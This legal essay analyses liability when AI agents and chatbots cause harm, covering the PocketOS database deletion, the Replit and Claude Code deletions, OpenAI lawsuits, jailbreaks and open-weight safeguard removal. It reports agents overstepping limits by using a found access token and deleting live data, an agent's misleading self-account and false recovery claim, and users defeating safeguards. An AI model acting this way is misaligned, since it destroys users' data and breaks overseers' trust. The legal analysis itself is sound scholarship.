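*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway in nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

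The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's article on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also changed its system so that customers could undo any deletion within 48 hours. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, contacted a lawyer, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later.

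Crane describes the deletion as a violation of explicit safety rules, relying on a "confession" that the agent wrote when asked to explain itself. But the rules it quoted were general. The agent was never to guess, and it was not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's system instead. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but none of the quoted rules specifically forbade this deletion. The agent is therefore more accurately described as exceeding its authority than as breaking an instruction. A human engineer would have understood that the git rule also ruled out destroying a database, but a company that relies on an agent to draw that inference has taken less care than one that spells out the prohibition.

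The confession is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the record of the commands is much better. The agent wrote the confession afterwards, in reply to an angry customer, and language models tend to produce what the reader seems to want. In similar circumstances, Replit's agent made a false statement about recovery.

An agent can also break an instruction while trying to follow it. In September 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The user had told it to modify only a test copy, but a link between folders caused it to misread where the copy ended, according to Cross (2026), *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Denying the agent access to the real files would have prevented this loss, but making it more obedient would not have.

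### Superseding cause, or the risk that made the conduct careless

Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, if the likelihood that someone would act in a certain way is part of what made the defendant careless, that act does not end the defendant's responsibility, even if it is a crime. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A contractor had failed to put an adequate barrier around a street excavation. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into the site, hitting a worker, who was severely burned by hot enamel. The contractor blamed the driver, but the court upheld the verdict against the contractor because the purpose of a barrier is to stop cars from entering the site.

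The same reasoning applies to a company that gives an agent the power to delete data and relies on a written rule to stop it from doing so. Any further safeguard would guard against the agent ignoring the rule. If a careful company would have added one, then leaving it out was careless because the agent might disobey, and the company cannot call that disobedience a superseding cause. This argument works only if the company had reason to expect disobedience.

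A defendant who says "we told it not to" may supply some of the proof that the harm was foreseeable. People seldom forbid what they think cannot happen, so a specific prohibition is evidence that its author foresaw the danger. The rule about git commands suggests that somebody expected coding agents to do irreversible damage. The defendant may still have taken reasonable care, but it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

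A developer would also have difficulty calling the agent's conduct a superseding cause, because the agent runs on the developer's own product. A superseding cause normally comes from outside, like a storm or another person's crime. A car maker could not escape liability by calling the failure of its own brakes a superseding cause. Karnow's comparison of an agent's misjudgements to fog was more plausible for his imaginary air traffic system, which combined programs from many sources, than for an agent built on one company's model. It is also more plausible for a user, who did not make the agent and may know little about how it fails.

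With prompt injection, the defendant can point to an outsider who meant to do harm. But section 449 covers crimes, and developers already test for this attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark. A developer that had published such tests could not call prompt injection unforeseeable, though good results would help show that it had taken care. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably ask why an agent that had just read a stranger's web page could still, for example, send money without anyone's approval. The attacker would be liable too, but the victim may never learn who it was.

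### Employees who stray from the job

Courts have long dealt with subordinates who disobey. Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. The employer remains liable when an employee departs slightly from the job (a "detour"), but not when the employee abandons it for personal purposes (a "frolic"). A delivery driver who stops for coffee is probably on a detour, while one who drives to another city to see a friend is on a frolic.

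Forbidding an act does not by itself protect an employer from liability for it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct other buses. One of them pulled across the road to block a rival, whose bus overturned. The English court held that the company could be liable because the driver was doing his job, in a forbidden way, for the company's benefit. On that approach, having told an agent not to do something would be no defence to much of what agents do wrong, because they are often trying to do the user's task. Cursor's agent, for example, was trying to solve PocketOS's login problem. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly or destructively "in service of a user's goals", which is close to the opposite of a frolic, where an employee leaves the job to pursue his own ends.

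The analogy fits less well when an agent seems to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The law of frolics depends on whose purposes the employee was serving, and an agent has no private life. A stray goal probably came from training, which the developer controls, or from something the agent read. A bigger problem is that an agent has no assets. A person injured by a driver on a frolic can sue the driver, but if the doctrine released the company behind an agent, the victim might have nobody to sue. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, which current agents cannot genuinely do.

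The agent's lack of intent seems easier to deal with. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts attribute an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it without treating the agent as a legal person. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, when it refused to let the airline blame its chatbot for what the chatbot had told a customer. California has since barred defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

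Plaintiffs can avoid much of this difficulty by suing the company for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian describe two such claims. Negligent selection concerns how a company chose its agent, and negligent supervision concerns how it monitored the agent afterwards. An employer that hires a driver it knows to be reckless is at fault whether or not the driver later goes off on personal business. A company that gives an agent unsupervised access to live data, knowing that agents sometimes ignore instructions, may be careless regardless of how the court describes the agent's conduct.

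### Yao's three types of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) keeps the doctrine of frolic and detour but applies it to only one of three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product liability law applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the system gives advice and the person carries it out, as when lawyers file a brief citing cases a chatbot supplied. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its goals or its course without checking with the user.

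Yao's main example of collaborative planning is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

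Yao compares this agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor specifies the result but leaves the methods to the contractor, and is generally not liable for how the work is done. Yao would therefore look first to the companies that built or supplied an agent able to make such a commitment without a spending limit or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

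To illustrate drift, Yao describes a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm although the user never asked for this, a scenario based partly on the allegations in *Garcia*. Yao calls this a "computational frolic" and concludes that it ends the user's responsibility and makes the developer strictly liable for a design defect. Employment law determines when an employer is released from liability, but it does not transfer that liability to whoever trained the employee. Yao therefore relies on product liability to hold the developer liable, and courts have not settled how far product liability applies to software.

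### Finding the departure in the logs

A court would decide which type of interaction was involved by examining the log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool use, approvals and the agent's intermediate reasoning. Yao proposes that the court classify the step that caused the harm by asking four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk action, such as one that was irreversible or legally significant, without confirmation?

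If there is a chain, the agent chose an unauthorised means to the user's goal, and the rules for collaborative planning apply. If there is no chain, or the agent pursued a new goal that it never raised with the user, the case is drift. The answer to the last question determines whether the agent should have asked first.

On Crane's account, the PocketOS agent deleted the volume to get past an obstacle in its task, so the deletion was an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The Replit deletion is harder to classify. No change during a freeze could serve Lemkin's immediate wishes, which suggests drift, but the agent may have been trying to repair a database that looked empty, and Lemkin did want a working app.

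None of the questions directly covers whether anyone had forbidden the step. A prohibition could count only as a limit on the agent's permissions, so an agent that ignored eleven warnings might be in the same category as one that received none. This is a weakness because the warnings are relevant to what each party knew and how the user behaved.

The company most likely to be sued will often control the agent's log. Yao would let courts hold missing or altered records against that company, or require it to prove that it was not responsible. This seems fair where the company could easily have kept the records, and would discourage companies from recording as little as possible.

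### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao's proposed standard of care, the "Reasonable Agent Standard", applies to how companies design agents. It would require an agent to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it, to show its sources and how uncertain it is when giving advice, and to check periodically during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The company controlling the records would have to keep logs that nobody could alter undetected.

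The standard's main practical advantage is that a jury could check for these features without understanding how the model works. The standard would also make it harder for a company to defend itself by pointing to a user's decision to switch on an autonomous mode. Yao would treat an informed and specific choice as a reason to increase the user's share of the blame, but permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing defamatory claims about someone.

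However, a feature can be present without being effective. According to Crane, Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, but they did not stop this one. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. No one has tested the standard against court decisions or ordinary users' behaviour. It would be most useful as a list of precautions to consider, with the jury still deciding whether each was adequate.

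### Permissions, knowledge and the power to stop the agent

After an accident, a company may prefer to blame the person using its tool. Engineers at Amazon Web Services allowed its coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and an outage followed in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed the outage to "user error". Courts in most states can divide damages among several careless parties, including the plaintiff, so they do not have to place all the blame on either the user or the company.

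The losses at SaaStr and PocketOS were financial, so disputes over them would probably depend mainly on contracts. How fault is divided would matter more if someone had been hurt and the case were about negligence. Suppose the deleted PocketOS database had held a clinic's allergy records, and a patient had died after a doctor prescribed the wrong drug. The patient's family could ask who had set the agent's permissions, who knew that agents behaved like this, and who could have stopped it.

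Replit set the permissions in Lemkin's case, giving its agent direct access to live data. Lemkin accepts some fault for not realising that the test and live versions of his app shared a database. At PocketOS, Crane had created the token to manage web domains and left it where the agent could find it. He says every Railway token had full permissions and there was no warning of this. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS made a mistake that Railway's design encouraged, and a jury could reasonably blame both companies.

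Several companies knew something of the danger before the PocketOS deletion. In February 2026 Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that the model sometimes took "risky actions without first seeking user permission". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a separate Anthropic report that noted "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal trials. This closely resembles what happened at PocketOS.

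On 7 April, Anthropic published more test results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40–48% of runs of one coding test, compared with 18–25% for Mythos Preview. Researchers had supplied the beginning of the model's response in that test, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be different. Even so, Anthropic would find it hard to say that the behaviour was a surprise.

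Crane reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Railway's documentation already warned that deletion through its programming interface was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee repeated this to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that Railway's own agent had deleted a database when asked to analyse a connection error. If Railway learned of that incident before 24 April, the case against it would be considerably stronger.

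Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. It already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, and it extended this protection to its programming interface within days of the loss. Cursor could have required approval for unfamiliar commands that used a newly found token. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere. Anthropic could have trained the model further but had no direct control over the token or the database.

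In the imagined clinic case, a jury might therefore assign most of the blame to the hosting company and Cursor, and a smaller share to the clinic. Anthropic's share would depend on whether releasing the model with this tendency was reasonable. Anthropic could argue that it had warned the companies building on its model. Yao notes that a drug maker can sometimes satisfy its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors, and a developer might ask a court to treat deployers like those doctors. Such a rule would protect the developer only against a claim that it failed to warn, not against a claim that the design was defective.

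### When a written prohibition is enough

Whether a written prohibition is reasonable care depends on how often the agent disobeys, how much damage it can do and what a stronger safeguard would cost. In a hypothetical case, an agent has 1,000 opportunities a year to take a shortcut by deleting data and ignores a rule against it 1% of the time, so it makes ten forbidden deletions a year. If each costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200,000, and a company that knew the failure rate would be careless not to spend $30,000 on a lock that prevented them. If the company could reverse each deletion for $200, the expected loss would be only $2,000, and the written rule would be enough.

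Whether a user has taken reasonable care can depend on what they know about the agent, even if all other facts are the same. A new user who tells an agent to leave live data alone, and has no reason to think it will disobey, has probably taken reasonable care. Once the agent has ignored that instruction, repeating it in capital letters is very little extra precaution. Lemkin's eleven warnings would help him prove that the deletion was unauthorised, but Replit could use them to argue that he knew the agent was not obeying him. He could answer that Replit had given him no way to enforce the freeze, though a careful user might have stopped working with the agent or made a separate copy of the data.

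A company selling agents to thousands of customers has much less excuse for relying on written instructions alone, because it can measure how often the agents disobey them across all its customers. Crane describes system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, as "advisory, not enforcing". Limits on what an agent can access still work when the model misunderstands or ignores the text, and they also reduce the damage from prompt injection.

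A separate copy of the data can protect users even from harmful acts they never thought to forbid. On 4 November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

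## Misuse that a developer should expect

An agent that does exactly what it is told can still cause harm if its user is careless or malicious. The developer will then blame the user, but under the *Restatement* rule on superseding causes, that defence fails if a careful developer would have guarded against such a user.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station blamed the teenagers, but California's highest court upheld the verdict against the station because the risk that excited young listeners would drive recklessly was what made the contest careless.

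A federal appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly about crime in *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970). A landlord had let security lapse in a large apartment building while robberies and assaults in its hallways increased, and an intruder then attacked a tenant. The court held that the landlord had owed her reasonable protection because it knew of the earlier crimes and was the only one who could make the hallways safer.

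Courts have been less willing to hold the supplier of an ordinary material liable for an extraordinary crime. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the Port Authority sued the makers of fertiliser that the bombers had turned into explosives, arguing that a different formula would have been harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999 because it considered the attack unforeseeable and the bombers' conduct a superseding cause.

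### Foreseeable misuse in product liability and the EU AI Act

American courts generally hold manufacturers responsible for dangers in the foreseeable misuse of a product as well as in its intended use. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on the seat to change a light bulb. In *LeBoeuf v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver drove a Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles an hour on tyres that were not safe at that speed, and the tread came off. A federal appeals court held the car's maker, Ford, liable for inadequate warnings. Ford had promoted the car for its performance, so it should have expected some owners to drive it very fast.

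The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13) as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The definition does not distinguish mistakes from malice, and its reference to other AI systems suits agents, which often interact with other agents. It determines which risks companies must assess but does not by itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

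The definition is also partly circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. And it depends on the system's intended purpose, which is easy to state for a medical scanner but not for a general-purpose agent whose developer says it can do almost anything.

### Careless users, vulnerable users and criminals

The case for developer liability is usually strongest when a user was merely careless. Among millions of users, some will stop paying attention or approve a request without reading it. A developer can measure how often this happens and design for it, and most of the precautions barely inconvenience other users.

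A developer knows that its customers include vulnerable people, such as children and people in a mental health crisis, but may not know which customers are vulnerable. A warning may not help them much. However, the developer has to judge a person's state of mind from text, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions.

The argument for holding a developer liable is weakest when the misuse is a deliberate crime. A criminal chooses the harm, may hide the purpose of a request and can try another system after a refusal. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained handguns no duty of care in marketing and distribution. The court was concerned about the number of possible plaintiffs and the makers' lack of control over criminals.

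A company's knowledge of a particular person can make a crime easier to foresee than ordinary carelessness. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province later sued OpenAI, alleging that staff had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders had rejected a recommendation to tell the police. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had more warning of this crime than most companies have of ordinary carelessness.

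A warning does not automatically create a duty to act on it. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens, but it based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its users. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits by victims and families.

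### *Benavides v. Tesla* and the inattentive driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

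Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla over Autopilot's design and warnings, arguing that the company had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. McGee settled with them. Tesla went to trial, where it blamed McGee alone and denied that the car was defective, according to CBT News. Carscoops quotes the company's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

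In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, a third of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the amount Tesla owed to about $243 million, almost twice the total loss.

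Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and business groups have asked that court to throw out the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects to making carmakers adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) attacks the punitive damages and denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, joined the Chamber's brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Its involvement suggests that software companies expect the ruling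 to matter beyond cars.

The verdict fits the ordinary rule on foreseeable carelessness. Tesla relied on McGee's attention to make Autopilot safe, as Uber had relied on its operator's in Tempe, so his inattention was the main danger Tesla had to plan for. The jury divided the fault, so it could also give most of the blame to McGee, who was looking for his phone. Developers whose agents rely on user supervision are in a similar position, though one jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

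### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the terms of use

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. It also includes claims for unfair competition and wrongful death, and a survival action, a claim Adam could have brought had he lived.

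Adam's parents describe his death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT brought up suicide 1,275 times.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). Its terms prohibited teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's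 blame for teen's suicide*).

Defendants usually plead every available defence at the start to avoid losing any, so the word "unforeseeable" may not mean much. But it is hard to reconcile with terms of use that specifically mention self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, makes a different objection, that Adam broke the terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

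A breach of the terms could still reduce the damages if a jury found Adam partly at fault. But a company cannot decide by contract what reasonable care requires, and California lets minors cancel most of their contracts. OpenAI has a better argument in the referrals and the claim that Adam hid his intentions. If he hid them well enough, a careful company might not have recognised the danger.

The alleged 200 flags count against that argument, because they suggest that OpenAI's software did detect it. Both accounts could be partly true, since Adam may have been open in some messages and evasive in others. The jury would then have to decide what a careful company does when its software keeps flagging a teenager's messages, and whether another referral is an adequate response when many earlier ones have not worked.

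No jury has yet considered OpenAI's defence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many later suits against the company in California's state courts are now part of a single coordinated proceeding.

### *Florida v. OpenAI* and planned violence

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four allege unfair or deceptive business practices, and the others include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for design defects and missing warnings, and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as public health or safety. The state asks for damages, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

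The state cites two mass shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Florida alleges that ChatGPT answered when the accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, asked how many victims would attract national attention, when the student union was busiest and how to operate his gun. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. The other is the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The state also lists several suicides and other killings in which it says ChatGPT played a part.

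Florida alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe when people use it as intended "or in a manner reasonably foreseen" by OpenAI, and that the company had a duty to warn about unintended uses too. The warning claim is hard to connect to the shootings, because a notice that ChatGPT may help with violence would hardly have deterred someone who wanted that help, and the victims would never have seen it. The claim fits the suicides better, because a parent who read the warning might have intervened.

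The design claim is more plausible, but Florida describes the alternative design vaguely, as a chatbot without the harmful features. A lawsuit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died at FSU, is more specific. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate a plan for imminent harm.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the FSU shooting. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" with information widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits by victims and families, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also relied on the First Amendment, which Joshi says cannot protect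 its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The argument about information has precedents on both sides. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and nobody has shown that OpenAI intends anything similar. Courts may also follow the ruling in *Garcia* and consider the chatbot's design separately from what it said.

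OpenAI's point that the information was public mainly concerns factual causation. If a shooter could have found the same answers in a few minutes with a search engine, ChatGPT's answers may have made no difference. But the plaintiffs can reply that a search engine handles each query separately, while ChatGPT uses earlier messages to make its answers more helpful and could also use them to detect warning signs. For example, a question about the busiest hour at a student union is innocent by itself but alarming after questions about notoriety and guns.

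If a jury found OpenAI negligent over the FSU shooting, the company could owe more in damages than if the shooter had harmed people through carelessness. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's highest court held that a store with poor security could not reduce its share of the damages by blaming the gunman who shot a customer, because security is supposed to protect people from gunmen. Florida's legislature changed this rule in 2023 for claims against property owners, and a developer would ask the court for similar treatment.

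The public nuisance claim would let Florida rely on harm to the public as a whole instead of proving how ChatGPT affected each victim. Courts disagree about whether nuisance law allows this. In 2021, for instance, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment, ruling that nuisance law did not apply to the sale of products.

The case is still at an early stage. In September 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). In October eight more states filed suits with similar claims. Bernard and Hendrix point out that courts in nine states may now consider many of the same questions in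 parallel and could reach different answers.

### How much warning is enough

Past incidents are the most familiar evidence that misuse was foreseeable, but they must predate the injury. Joshi said of the FSU shooting that "it's happened before". Florida's complaint gives some support for this, citing a man who used ChatGPT to help plan an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, fifteen weeks before the shooting. Most of the deaths on the state's list came after the shooting, so they are better evidence for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, whose case concerns events in February 2026.

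The earlier incidents also have to be similar to the harm at issue. A series of suicides would warn a developer that long, intimate conversations with distressed users are dangerous, but would give little warning that strangers might use its product to plan a shooting. Lawyers will argue about how to describe the earlier incidents, much as they do about the harm itself.

A developer should expect more misuse when misuse is easy, because more people will attempt it and succeed. Florida alleges that anyone with a free account can get tailored advice about weapons. If a plain question is enough to get that advice, a developer should expect some dangerous people to ask it. Far fewer people will manage misuse that requires weeks of work and specialist skill, although those few may be especially dangerous.

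Severity can justify precautions against unlikely misuse. Under the Hand formula, a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10,000, the same as a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 loss. A developer may therefore have to guard against its agent helping someone make biological weapons, even if hardly any users would seek that help. A judge who asks only whether the crime was probable may overlook the need for such precautions, because severity does not make the misuse more likely.

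Proof that a safeguard was failing is often better evidence than any of these, because it concerns the defendant's own product. Florida cites a 2025 study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and obtained plans for drug use and self-harm from ChatGPT. It also cites a *Mother Jones* journalist who obtained advice in May 2026 while pretending to plan a mass shooting. The journalist's test came too late to show what OpenAI should have known before either shooting. The study's tests came before Tumbler Ridge but concerned a different danger. OpenAI would find it very hard to claim that any similar failure after those dates was unforeseeable.

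### Users who defeat the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Some users get past both. The developer will argue that it took care, that the user deliberately defeated its precautions, and that this broke the causal chain.

New York law offers the developer some support. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a young worker's hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it knew the factory was altering the machines. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

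However, someone who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has not altered the product. They type words into it, as every user does, and it responds as its developer built it to. The better comparison is a safety gate that opens if a worker pushes it in a certain way. The gate's manufacturer would have to explain why it opened and whether the company knew it could open that way.

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard should therefore count. If users commonly get past it by rephrasing a question, a jury could find that it was never adequate. If a determined expert defeated several well-tested layers of safeguards, the developer probably took reasonable care. The developer may also win on factual causation, because someone that skilled and persistent might have defeated any safeguard a careful company would have used.

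A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also keep studying how users defeat its safeguards, repairing them and closing accounts. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The date when OpenAI learned of this weakness could matter a great deal in the case, because a developer that knows of such a weakness and doesn't fix it can no longer reasonably believe in the safeguard.

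### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, repair it or take it back. Users can retrain it to stop refusing requests, often at very little cost compared with the original training.

Since developers know this, they can hardly argue that the removal of safeguards is unforeseeable. Their better defence is *Robinson*, because retraining a model alters it. In a case about a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, New York's highest court recognised an exception to that defence for products that a manufacturer deliberately builds to work without the safety feature. Plaintiffs could argue that an open-weight developer does much the same by inviting people to modify its model. The developer would answer that it invited improvements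 and never meant anyone to remove the safeguards.

A developer that cannot intervene after releasing a model has to take precautions beforehand. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, give trusted users access first, or retrain a copy to find out what the model could do if misused. A developer that tests only whether the model refuses harmful requests is measuring a protection it knows users can remove. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

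Breach would then depend on whether the company was careless in releasing the weights. The release probably added little danger if the retrained copy could do little more than other free models already could. But if the copy gave amateurs serious help with a weapon, a jury could find that a careful company would have kept the weights private. The victim would still have to prove which model the criminal used.

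### The case for leaving responsibility with the user

Developers have serious arguments against liability for misuse, especially criminal misuse. A general-purpose tool can help with almost any task, including almost any crime. Nobody holds phone companies liable for calls between conspirators, although the companies know that such calls happen. If knowing that some customers will be criminals were enough for liability, a developer would become an insurer for crimes it did not want and could not individually predict.

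There is also a moral argument against holding developers liable for misuse. A person who decides to kill is responsible for that decision, and also blaming whoever supplied information can make the killing seem less like that person's choice. Adults are generally entitled to information without explaining why they want it, and a developer that expected to be liable for its users' choices would have reason to question, watch and report them.

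Over-restriction would also take useful functions away from people who would not misuse them. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is fatal, and a woman leaving a violent partner may need to know how he could track her phone. Security staff have to study attacks to prevent them. A developer worried about lawsuits will tend to make its agent refuse too much, because victims of misuse can sue, whereas people who are needlessly refused help almost never do. Some writers add that liability discourages products whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer.

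Reporting dangerous users has a similar drawback. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that caught 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users would produce 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. A company that reported every flagged user to the police would waste a lot of police time and expose many innocent people to suspicion.

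These arguments are persuasive against making developers liable for all foreseeable misuse, but negligence law doesn't do that. The plaintiff must also prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, and a jury can count lost privacy and useless refusals as part of a precaution's burden. In the filtering example, paying staff $10 to review each alarm would cost about $1 million, which might well be reasonable if it let the company identify even a few of the attackers. The phone company comparison is also weaker for software that reads every message and writes the reply.

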